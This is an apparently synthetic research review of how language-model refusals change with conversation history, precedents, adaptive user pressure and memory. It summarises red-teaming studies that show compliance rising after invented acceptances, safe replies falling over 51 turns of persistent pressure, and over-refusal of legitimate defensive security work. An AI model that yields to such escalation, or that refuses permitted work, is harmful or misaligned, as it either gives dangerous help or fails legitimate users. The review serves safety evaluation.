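# How refusals and caution in language models change with repeated exposure in long contexts and persistent memory

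## Refusal thresholds and how earlier text could move them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece, or token, at a time. Companies that sell these models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A reply that declines to help is a refusal, and a reply that helps without holding back anything material is compliance. A model that refuses too little gives dangerous help. A model can also refuse ordinary questions from nurses, locksmiths and security researchers, an error called over-refusal.

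Safety tests often put a single request to the model with nothing before it. But users ask ten related questions in an afternoon, argue with a refusal, paste in a long report, or come back a week later to a product that has kept notes on them. So it matters whether a model becomes less cautious about a kind of request as it recurs (desensitization) or more cautious (sensitization). These terms describe only behaviour and do not imply that anything inside the model resembles habituation, the process by which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

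### What a model reads before it replies

The context is all the text a model reads before it replies: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages, any documents, and any memory the software has loaded. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text used in training. Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

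A model's reply depends on its weights, the context, and some randomness in the choice of each token. The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they don't change during an ordinary conversation. The context grows because the software sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier replies, through the model each time it needs a new reply. A request that would have stood alone at the start may later follow twenty similar requests and their answers. The model then receives a different input, so it can respond differently to the request without any further training.

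Late in a conversation, though, the context may be missing some of the earlier text. When space runs short, some chat products drop the oldest messages first. Others have the model replace the conversation so far with a summary, a process Anthropic calls compaction, and the summary can lose details. An early refusal might be dropped from the context or reduced to half a sentence. Persistent memory, meaning records from earlier sessions that the software loads into later ones, also affects the model through its context. In Claude's case, the notes go before the user's first message.

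### Changes on the provider's side

If an assistant now answers a request it declined in June, the user may be talking to a different model. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keep the weights fixed for each model ID and to release any updated version under a new one. Other parts of the system, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can still change under the same ID.

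Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort such changes into three layers. The model layer covers new weights, and the system layer covers revised system prompts, classifiers and routing. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, as well as the substitution of one model for another during a session. This substitution is especially problematic here because it could look exactly like an effect of the conversation.

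Refusal rates can change over time even without a long conversation. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the same Wikipedia passages every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more of the passages related to Israel. The requests had not changed, so the cause must have been on the provider's side. Experimenters studying context can mostly avoid this problem by testing all the histories on one model ID over a short period. They can also repeat a fixed set of questions and compare the pattern of answers with an earlier one. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed this check in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* to detect a swapped model behind an unchanged name.

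### A simple model of the threshold

Suppose a model assigns each request a level of harm, h, and tends to decline when h exceeds some level θ, its refusal threshold. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the model needs a probability:

P(comply) = σ(θ − h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance of compliance is one half when h equals θ, and it approaches 1 as h falls further below θ and 0 as h rises further above it. A higher θ therefore means a more permissive model. Researchers infer both h and θ from replies rather than observing them directly.

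The formula comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that separates a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, give the same formula as the simplest model of a safe reply. Their θ runs in the opposite direction. It stands for robustness, so a higher value means fewer unsafe replies. They also generated ten replies to every prompt, because a single reply is too noisy to estimate a probability from.

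Now some invented numbers. A request has h = 2 and the model has θ = 1, so the chance of compliance is σ(−1), or 27%. Thirty messages later the same request gets compliance 62% of the time, which is σ(0.5). The gap θ − h has grown by 1.5. At least two histories fit:

| | θ | h | θ − h | P(comply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Later, if the threshold moved | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
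| Later, if the reading of the request changed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

Any mixture of the two would fit equally well, because compliance depends only on the difference between θ and h. Replies to this one request, however many there are, cannot determine θ and h separately.

If the user mentioned earlier that she manages the network she wants to test, her request is less worrying than it was, and h should fall. If θ has moved instead, the model is giving help that it still rates as harmful, and it may be just as lenient with other requests.

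The curve also means that a test made only of clear-cut requests could miss a shift that more than doubles compliance in the middle of the range. The same move in θ, from 1 to 2.5, raises compliance from 98.2% to 99.6% for a plainly innocent request (h = −3) and from 0.7% to 2.9% for a flagrant one (h = 6). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the general point that a test item is most informative about a model that is about equally likely to pass or fail it.

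The formula is too simple to describe real models. It assumes that every request separates cautious models from permissive ones equally sharply. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, the sharpness varied about tenfold within each benchmark, so they gave each item its own slope a, using σ(a(θ − h)) in the notation here. The formula also uses a single θ for all topics, but a long conversation about lock-picking might move the threshold for lock-picking without moving the one for medicines.

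### Telling a moved threshold from a changed reading

Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones gets part of the way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. They hold the requests fixed and vary the system prompt. A refused harmful request counts as a hit (rate H) and a refused harmless one as a false alarm (rate FA). With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, they compute

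d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures general reluctance to refuse. Early in a conversation, a hypothetical model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so d′ is about 2 and c is about 0. Later it refuses only 50% of harmful requests. If its refusals of harmless requests have fallen to 2%, d′ is still about 2 but c has risen to about 1, which means the model separates the two kinds of request as well as before but refuses less of both. If its refusals of harmless requests have instead risen to 50%, c is unchanged but d′ is 0, which means the model no longer separates them. A tester who looked only at harmful requests would see refusals fall from 84% to 50% in both cases.

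This still does not show whether the history changed θ or h. If it made every request look less harmful by the same amount, c would rise and d′ would stay the same, just as they would if the threshold had moved. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of the evidence that does not come from the model's decision to refuse or comply.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found such a measure for a related problem, whether a model thinks an action is warranted. They ask, for example, whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, and compute by rule how far it would bring the room towards normal humidity. The model's criterion is the point on that scale at which it starts to answer "Yes". A preference for the word "No" would also affect this measure, so they repeat the questions in a reversed wording where "No" means that the model should act. A similar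 scale for refusals would be harder to build, because harm is much harder to compute by rule than humidity.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports experiments in which researchers pushed a model's internal activity along chosen directions. Pushing along one direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along another tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal assessment of harm. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that couples the two directions, starts from the same separation. This separation is a fair reason to keep h and θ apart in the formula, although neither direction corresponds exactly to h or θ.

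### What changes together in a long conversation

Consider someone who puts a twelfth question about lock-picking to an assistant. By then, several things about the context have changed at once:

- It is longer, and the system prompt, with whatever it contains about safety, lies further back.
- The topic has recurred, so words about locks make up much of what the model reads.
- The user may have pushed, by complaining about a refusal, rephrasing the question, or explaining that he is a locksmith.
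- The model's own earlier answers are there too. Each is a precedent, an earlier acceptance or refusal that the model can see, and it may invite more of the same.

If the twelfth answer is laxer than the first, any of these could be responsible. They also reinforce each other, since users tend to apply pressure after a refusal and ask a follow-up question after a concession. The questions usually change too, from general to specific, so a change in the replies may only reflect a change in what people ask.

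### Four ways to separate the causes

The most direct remedy is a probe, a fixed test request that the researcher puts to the model after different histories. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this with real cybersecurity questions. The model receives a question either alone or after an invented exchange in which the assistant has already accepted or refused an earlier copy of it. They score replies as refusal, compliance or bounded assistance, which is useful help with the operational part withheld. They separately code provider blocks, where the company's filter stops the request and the model writes nothing. This design can show that a visible precedent changes the answer to an identical request, but not that answers the model gave of its own accord would have the same effect, because the researchers wrote the history.

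A test can also generate the conversation history as it runs. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) have a second copy of the tested model play a user who persistently pursues a harmful goal, and a separate classifier labels each of the assistant's replies safe or unsafe. Their longest conversations reach a depth of 101 turns, where each message from either party is one turn, so the assistant replies 51 times. This setup can show whether safe replies become rarer as a pressured conversation goes on, but it can't separate the effects of the pressure, the length and the model's earlier concessions. Salmani and Lewis also score the simulated user's messages, which helps to check whether the user has simply become more aggressive, though imperfectly, because a mild-sounding follow-up can pursue the same harmful goal.

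Length is in principle the easiest of the four factors to isolate, because researchers can add text that has nothing to do with the request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) add between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after descriptions of tasks for agents (models that carry out several steps with software tools). Some of the padding is random tokens and some is unrelated fiction. They also try Wikipedia articles on the subject of the task and descriptions of other tasks, which are not strictly irrelevant and so provide a useful comparison. Irrelevant padding can show that refusals change with length when no request recurs, but not what recurrence would add. A model given 200,000 tokens of noise may also decline because it can no longer make out the task, and a count of refusals would include that as caution.

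Memory that builds up over weeks needs a different control, because the work also changes over those weeks. An assistant that handles a company's email may make more unsafe disclosures in its sixth month because the email has become more sensitive. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore save snapshots of an agent's memory after different numbers of past interactions and test each snapshot with the same probes. The probes are not saved to memory, so one test cannot affect the next. The researchers also give every probe to the same model with no memory. For office assistants, they attribute an unsafe reply to memory only if the model without memory answered safely and they can trace the unsafe content to something the agent retrieved. These comparisons can show that accumulated records cause unsafe behaviour, but they do not by themselves show that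 the refusal threshold has moved. The typical failure is a leak, such as one patient's details appearing in a reply to another, and it can happen on a harmless request that the model should not refuse.

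## The same cybersecurity request after an earlier acceptance or refusal

Cybersecurity questions are useful for testing whether a model's caution has changed. The same explanation of how attackers get past a login limit can help an administrator or an intruder, so many of these questions fall near the point where models start to refuse. Yang and colleagues published a test built from such questions, 3R-Bench, in September 2026.

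### The questions, the models and the filter

The questions come from Security StackExchange, a public forum where people ask about real systems. Three cybersecurity experts reviewed 300 candidates and kept 150 that all three accepted, 50 in each of three risk classes. Benign questions have a clear legitimate purpose. Ambiguous questions could serve attack or defence, or leave it unclear whether the person has permission. High-risk questions are requests for working instructions for something potentially harmful.

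Yang and colleagues asked eight models each question on its own. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; Qwen3-Next 80B; GLM-5; and MiniMax M2.5. The researchers labeled each result as refusal, bounded assistance, compliance or provider block. AI helped with the labeling, and experts reviewed 200 of the replies.

The models responded to the high-risk questions in different ways, and refusal rates alone would not show most of these differences. MiniMax M2.5 split between refusing and complying, Luna mostly gave bounded assistance, and Qwen3-Next mostly complied. With Sol, the company's filter often stopped the request before any reply appeared.

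The filter's decisions can also depend on earlier activity from the same account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that can delay or block a reply. Earlier wording from OpenAI tied such checks to "recent activity on your account" as well as to the request. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that an organisation can temporarily lose access to the model if its traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity. A tester who sends hundreds of security questions from one account could therefore see more blocks towards the end, with no change in the model or in what it reads. Yang and colleagues count a block as a failure to comply in all their main rates but also report blocks separately.

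### Compliance after each precedent

The main experiment used the 50 ambiguous questions. Before the final question, each model saw an invented history in which the user had already asked the same thing twice and the assistant had given the same reply both times, an acceptance in one version and a refusal in the other. The final question was the same in both versions, so any difference in the results must come from the history or from chance. Fifty questions and eight models give 400 matched pairs.

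| History before the question | Complied | Rate | Log-odds | Shift from direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 301 of 400 | 75.3% | 1.11 | |
| Refused twice | 231 of 400 | 57.8% | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| Accepted twice | 324 of 400 | 81.0% | 1.45 | +0.34 |

In 106 pairs, the model withheld something after an earlier refusal and complied after an earlier acceptance. In 13 pairs, it did the reverse. If the histories made no difference, random variation would produce roughly equal numbers of each.

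Accepting an earlier request can also lead a model to help with a question the experts rated high-risk. MiniMax M2.5 refused one such question, about getting around a limit on login attempts, when asked it alone, but complied after an earlier request had been accepted.

Compliance fell by 17.5 percentage points after the refused precedent and rose by only 5.75 after the accepted one, so the refusal looks three times as powerful. Part of that difference arises because the starting rate of 75% has more room to fall than to rise. The log-odds column corrects for this. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the logistic function, so under the threshold formula they equal θ − h. On this scale, the refused precedent still has more than twice the effect of the accepted one. An acceptance as strong as the refusal would have raised compliance to about 87%.

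These are shifts in an average, and the 400 pairs include questions that a given model nearly always answers, where a precedent can barely change the response. For questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, the true shift is probably larger than 0.80.

### Why benign questions hardly move

After an earlier refusal, the models still complied with 397 of 400 benign requests. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the suppression does not extend uniformly to benign tasks. In practice they are right, since someone with a plainly innocent question will rarely notice any change. But the result doesn't show whether the threshold for refusal stayed the same.

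The 397 compliant replies out of 400 to benign questions are consistent with either no shift or a shift as large as the one for ambiguous questions. When the models received 25 of the benign questions directly, they complied 199 times out of 200, a log-odds of about 5.3. That rate predicts 398 compliant replies out of 400. Subtracting 0.80, the shift for ambiguous questions, leaves a log-odds of 4.5, or 98.9% compliance, which predicts about 396. Near the boundary between complying and refusing, the same shift removed 70 compliant replies out of 400.

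### An acceptance of something else

Acceptances are usually longer than refusals. In an earlier version of the paper, the accepted histories averaged 2,690 words and the refused ones 449, so length alone might have produced some of the gap. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a control on 20 questions with histories of matched length. They also added a history in which the assistant accepts an unrelated request.

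Compliance was 41.9% (67 of 160) after a refusal, 67.5% (108 of 160) after acceptance of an unrelated request, and 76.9% (123 of 160) after acceptance of the same request. The gap between refusal and acceptance remains after controlling for length, and most of it appears even when the accepted request was unrelated.

Any cooperative history may make models more willing to comply. Alternatively, the unrelated exchange may have almost no effect, and the refusal may account for most of the difference. The control can't distinguish between these explanations because it reports no direct baseline for its 20 questions. The main experiment's results slightly favor the second explanation. Its direct rate was about three quarters of the way up from the refused rate to the accepted rate, and in the control, the rate after an unrelated acceptance was at almost the same point between the refused and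 accepted rates. With only 20 questions, this could easily be a coincidence.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the precedent experiment with 20 questions, five of the models and three replies per condition. Compliance was again higher after an acceptance than after a refusal, this time by 15.7 points, and a refusal again lowered compliance below the rate for direct requests. That drop is better supported than the small gain from an acceptance over a direct request, which varied between evaluations.

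### Differences between models, and the cost of asking again

For seven of the eight models, compliance was higher after an acceptance than after a refusal. Fewer models showed a larger change after a refusal than after an acceptance. Terra did not show this asymmetry, and for MiniMax M2.5, acceptance changed compliance more than refusal did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied less after either precedent than on a direct request.

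Sonnet's result suggests a weakness in the comparison with direct requests. Both histories contain a precedent, but in both the user has also asked the same question twice already. It is odd to repeat a question in the same words after getting a full answer, and that alone may make a model warier.

Suppose repetition alone lowers the log-odds by r, while an earlier refusal lowers them by p and an earlier acceptance raises them by p. Then −p − r = −0.80 and p − r = +0.34, which gives p = 0.57 and r = 0.23. On these numbers, refusal and acceptance have equally large effects, and the whole asymmetry comes from a mild sensitization to the repeated question. The main experiment doesn't rule this out. Testing it would require another condition, in which the user repeats the question and the assistant neither accepts nor refuses. Repetition doesn't affect the difference between the refused and accepted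 histories, because the question recurs equally often in both.

### When the conversation breaks the task into steps

A second experiment used 75 of the questions, 25 from each risk class. A prewritten dialogue starts from the original request and breaks it into steps: an explanation, a feasibility assessment and a limited demonstration. The user then asks for another version, either adding nothing of substance (the neutral condition) or reporting that the demonstration did not work (the failure condition).

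Compliance fell from 445 of 600 direct requests (74.2%) to 343 of 600 requests after the neutral dialogue (57.2%), even though gradual escalation is a familiar way to get round a model's refusals. Of the matched pairs, 147 moved away from compliance and 45 moved towards it. Compliance was slightly higher in the failure condition, at 60.3%, but that difference varied when Yang and colleagues repeated the test. The overall fall appeared again, reaching 39 percentage points in the repeated panel of 20 questions and five models.

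The average fall in compliance is about as large as the one after a refused precedent, −0.77 in log-odds, but compliance with benign requests falls much more. It dropped from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200, whereas a uniform shift of −0.77 would have left about 198. The benign shift is closer to −3, though that figure is rough because the baseline had only one failure. The shift for the ambiguous and high-risk questions together is about −0.84.

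So a single shift in the refusal threshold doesn't explain the result well. A likelier cause is the difference between the requests. The dialogue ends with a request for another version of a demonstration, while the direct condition uses the original question, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ in format. A request for a second demonstration may look more harmful than a question about how something works. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the refusal threshold than the precedent experiment, in which the final request is identical.

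Compliance fell most for Opus, Sonnet and MiniMax M2.5. It rose for Sol and Terra because the provider blocks that had stopped some of their direct requests disappeared. That rise is poor evidence that either model became more permissive, since there is no way to tell how a model would have responded to a blocked request.

Yang and colleagues also searched the replies for references to the earlier dialogue. These appeared in 57 of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal (54.3%) and 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant (4.7%). This fits the idea that the models refused because of the history. However, refusals usually give a reason, unlike answers, so some gap would appear anyway. The stated reason may also differ from what actually changed the reply. Yang and colleagues call the audit exploratory and draw no conclusion from it about the mechanism.

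### Invented precedents and genuine ones

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the assistant's earlier replies. If a model refuses a question on its own and then refuses it again, the first refusal may have had no influence, because the model may simply tend to refuse that question. Writing the earlier replies removes that problem, but the model might never have produced those replies itself.

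Some models can detect when text in their side of a conversation was inserted by someone else. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers small independent games or big-budget ones, so that safety training would not explain the reaction. In one test, they invented an earlier answer that contradicted the model's stable choice, then asked for a final decision. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but, when asked, attributed the invented answer to itself.

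Claude Opus 4.6, one of the eight models in 3R-Bench, scored highest, at 0.80, in a separate test of detecting replaced replies. This means that, given one original reply and one replacement, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Models rarely mentioned the tampering unless asked.

This could distort the 3R-Bench results in either direction. If a model returns to its usual behaviour without comment, the earlier acceptance or refusal will seem to have less effect than it really does. But a model that objects to the invented replies may refuse to continue a conversation it would have continued if the replies had been its own. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Opus 4.5 disowns the earlier replies in a conversation about fraud and declines to continue. Yang and colleagues found refusals that refer to earlier dialogue, and some of these may also be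 objections to invented replies.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing genuine precedents. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, worked through tasks over several turns. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with a bare acknowledgement in place of each of the model's earlier replies, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set with a control for length, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements as long as the originals, so the shorter context did not explain the gain.

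These scores measure success at tasks such as coding and arithmetic, not willingness to help, but they show that a model's own earlier words can change what it does later. The same procedure would work for refusals. Researchers would let the model refuse or accept by itself, replace that reply with a neutral one, and ask again.

The histories in the precedent experiment were also limited to two earlier exchanges, so the results can't show whether the effect of refusals would grow, level off or fade with more repetitions. Yang and colleagues suggest varying the number of repetitions to measure how the effect changes.

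### When the history should change the answer

A model that ignored everything before the last message would be consistent but often wrong. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with everyday tasks. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to use the same board for a cold tomato dish. One analysis edits a single earlier message so that the danger is either present or cleared, and leaves the final request unchanged.

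All three of the newer models with reported results responded strongly to the edit. Users need the answer to change here, even though the request is identical. GPT-6 Sol told the user to proceed in 17.2% of cases with the danger present and 85.0% with it cleared. The rates were 3.3% and 73.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 6.7% and 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Unlike the edited messages in Deng and colleagues' test, which change the facts of the situation, a precedent in 3R-Bench adds almost no facts beyond an assistant's earlier verdict. An earlier acceptance doesn't make the user more trustworthy, so the rise in compliance after it is hard to justify. An earlier refusal is slightly more informative, because the user has heard "no" twice and asked again without offering a reason. But this is weak evidence of bad intent, since people repeat themselves when they think they have been misunderstood.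 Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should not help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, but it should also avoid assuming bad intent unnecessarily.

The direct rate of 75.3% should not be treated as the correct rate either. Limited help or even refusal can be reasonable when a question is ambiguous, so some replies that became more cautious after a refusal may have improved. The clearer fault is that two people with the same question and the same apparent purpose get different amounts of help.

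Caution is easier to justify in the decomposition experiment. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a proposal for refusal policies in cybersecurity, acknowledges that judging prompts in isolation can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. But legitimate defenders also work step by step, and their requests often sound like attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues used 2,390 real examples from a student cyber-defence competition and found that models refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack. In 3R-Bench, the step-by-step dialogue reduced compliant replies by 19 out of 200 for the benign questions, which experts had judged to have a clear legitimate purpose.

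## Repeated pressure over many turns

The histories in the precedent experiment were two exchanges long, and the user never argued. Salmani and Lewis studied much longer conversations, in which the user wants something harmful and sends up to 50 follow-up messages to get it. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. All three are small and well behind the leading commercial models, but no company can change their weights partway through an experiment.

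### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Every conversation starts from one of two fixed requests. One is for specialised medical advice, such as medication doses, that should normally come from a professional. The other is for dangerous information about building weapons. Salmani and Lewis don't publish the wording of either. A copy of the tested model plays the user, so both sides are equally capable. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier labels the replies.

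In the shorter experiment, the model writes two different replies to the opening request, the simulated user writes two follow-ups to each reply, and they continue this way. The number of messages doubles at every level, reaching 2^11 = 2,048 at depth 11, where the model writes its sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and request.

The longer experiment used a sample of conversations because a full tree to depth 101 would have about 2.5 × 10^30 paths. In each conversation, the two sides took turns without branching until the model had written 51 replies. There were 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

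| Model | Request | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe rate drops from 96% to 49% within five further replies, then to about 30% over the next 45. The later decline appears in every row and ranges from 16 to 23 points. Most earlier tests of this kind stopped after three to ten turns and would have missed it.

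The starting rates are less certain than the later ones because each tree has only two replies at its first level. Ten trees give 20 first-level replies, so a starting rate of "100%" means 20 out of 20. The true rate could be closer to 90%, but that would barely change the overall pattern.

Researchers who study attacks usually end a conversation once the attack succeeds. Salmani and Lewis let theirs continue, so a model that had given an unsafe reply could still go back to refusing, and the rate at depth 101 covers only the replies at that depth. The averages don't show what happened inside individual conversations. A safe rate of 15% could mean that the model had become equally likely to reply unsafely in every conversation, or that it had stopped replying safely in most conversations but still did so consistently in a few.

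### What the classifier counts

All of these figures depend on one classifier. Suppose it wrongly marks a safe reply as unsafe with probability a, and an unsafe reply as safe with probability b. If the true safe rate is s, the measured rate is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

and when s changes by some amount, the measured rate changes by (1 − a − b) times that amount. Errors at a constant rate therefore make a fall look smaller than it is and can't produce one out of nothing. Errors that become more common as the conversation goes on could. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may react to the alarming material before a reply as well as to the reply itself. They mention a comparison with scoring each turn separately but give no results from it.

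Besides refusals, a safe label would cover replies that change the subject or offer only general information. In the medical case, an unsafe label doesn't always mean serious harm, since a pharmacist might confirm the same dose. Part of the fall in safe replies there could be a fall in over-refusal. The fall is more concerning for the weapons request, where the rate of safe replies went from 100% to between 36% and 44%.

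Each figure for depth 101 is based on 2,500 conversations, so it should be accurate to within about two points for that request. But there are only two requests, which is too few to predict much about the results for others.

### Nineteen models and a persistent patient

A medical study with more models and better-checked judges suggests that the choice of request matters a lot. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor. Over ten exchanges (each a message and its reply), a simulated patient kept asking for something that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for a strained back. The doctor's instructions included the relevant guideline.

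Three models vote on whether the doctor agreed. Two physicians also judged 95 of the conversations, and their agreement with the vote was 0.957 and 0.936 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never agreed to a patient's request in 75 conversations each, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed in all 75. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan 52% of the time, so a test with only one of these requests could have made it look very firm or rather weak. The style of pressure made little difference, with frightened patients, demanding ones and those who cited studies all succeeding in 35% to 39% of conversations.

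So a model can withstand ten exchanges of pressure, at least when its instructions contain the right answer. But such instructions don't work reliably, since most of the 19 models had the same guidelines and still sometimes agreed. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested models on 600 five-turn dialogues with insistent patients and also found frequent unsafe agreement, which prompting only partly reduced.

These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above. Peng and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if the doctor agrees to the request at any point, and longer conversations give it more chances to do so. A model with a constant 2% chance of agreeing at each reply would agree at least once in 18% of ten-reply conversations and in 64% of 51-reply conversations, without becoming less cautious. Only a rate measured separately at each depth, like that of Salmani and Lewis, can show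 that caution has fallen.

### Whether the user's messages explain the fall

Unsafe replies could become more common without much change in the model if the simulated user gets better at asking as the conversation goes on. To check this, Salmani and Lewis also ran the user's messages through Llama Guard. It labelled many of the early messages unsafe, but the share labelled safe generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. Meanwhile, the share of safe replies from the model kept falling. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have brought safer replies. Salmani and Lewis therefore think that the accumulated history contributes to the fall, and that more openly harmful requests can't explain all of it.

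This argument is reasonable but, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, not conclusive. Once a model has begun to supply what the user wants, the user no longer needs to name it. A user who then writes "Can you be more specific?" is asking for more of the same, though the message looks harmless on its own. The milder messages could therefore result from the model's compliance.

The model simulating the user may also stop pressing. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) paired newer models for five exchanges, and some models playing the user declined to make the request at all. If that happened in the longer conversations, it probably made the replies safer and hid part of the fall in safety.

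Their results also show why the table above shouldn't be used to rank the models. When asked for one-sided essays against a scientific or historical consensus, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one in 65% of conversations with a copy of itself, Qwen3.5-397B in 28%, and Grok 4.20 in none. But Grok did write some when another model played the user, so a model tested against its own copy can look safe because the copy is bad at persuading it.

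Across all pairings, 6% of conversations had at least one such essay after the first exchange, 22% after the second and 26% after the third. The share rose by only about two points after that. Nogueira and colleagues expect longer conversations to add little. Salmani and Lewis found a slow decline that continued over 51 replies, which is a reason to doubt this, although they used different models and a different measure.

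### Repetition, length and earlier concessions

The number of requests, the length of the conversation and the model's earlier concessions all increase together in these conversations, so the design can't separate their effects. Sending exactly the same sentence every time would test the effect of repetition, and replacing the model's unsafe replies with refusals would test the effect of concessions. Salmani and Lewis suggest using human adversaries in future, but all three would still increase together with a persistent human.

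The closest thing to a test of pure repetition is *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of models as judges. It asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for verdicts such as whether a text was toxic, then challenged each verdict ten times. When the same mild challenge was repeated, the judges kept about 80% of their verdicts, and that share barely changed after the second challenge. When another model adapted each challenge to the conversation, the judges kept about 80% of their verdicts after the first challenge but only about 50% after all ten.

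Repeating a question seems to stop working quickly, while new arguments continue to work. The comparison is limited because a verdict is not a refusal and the researchers deliberately chose borderline items. Still, the simulated user in the 51-reply conversations could also adapt, which explains the late decline better than repetition alone.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed script with an adaptive user more directly in *The Slow Drift of Support*. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients with mental health problems, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 exchanges. Each conversation ended at the model's first breach, such as a promise that everything would certainly be fine or an offer to act as the patient's therapist.

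The two kinds of pressure led to a breach about equally often, in 87.3% of conversations with the script and 88% with the adaptive user. But the average breach came at exchange 9.21 with the script and 4.64 with the adaptive user. Some of this gap comes from the study's design, because the scripts begin with everyday conversation and make demanding requests later. One spends its first six exchanges on café work and roommate trouble. An adaptive user can make demanding requests sooner. The late breaches are therefore poor evidence that nine exchanges of sympathy had weakened the model's caution.

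Extra exchanges without pressure don't seem to reduce caution in the same way. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models in August 2026 on questions that ask for a critical opinion of an institution. Each model received the question either alone or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The harmless question made all nine models less likely to comply, by 3.7 to 34.5 points.

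*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often models refuse agent tasks after one exchange and over a whole multi-turn task. Four models refused more often in the longer setting, and four refused less often. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough check.

None of these experiments ran for fifty exchanges, but together they suggest that adaptive pressure is a stronger explanation than length or repetition alone. The effect of earlier concessions is harder to judge. In the cybersecurity test, two invented acceptances raised compliance only slightly above the rate for a direct request, but dozens of genuine ones might have a larger effect.

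### Medical answers that arrive one at a time

A user can also shift a model's answer without arguing. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested models against users who dispute a medical claim with growing force. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, instead revealed the options of multiple-choice questions one at a time.

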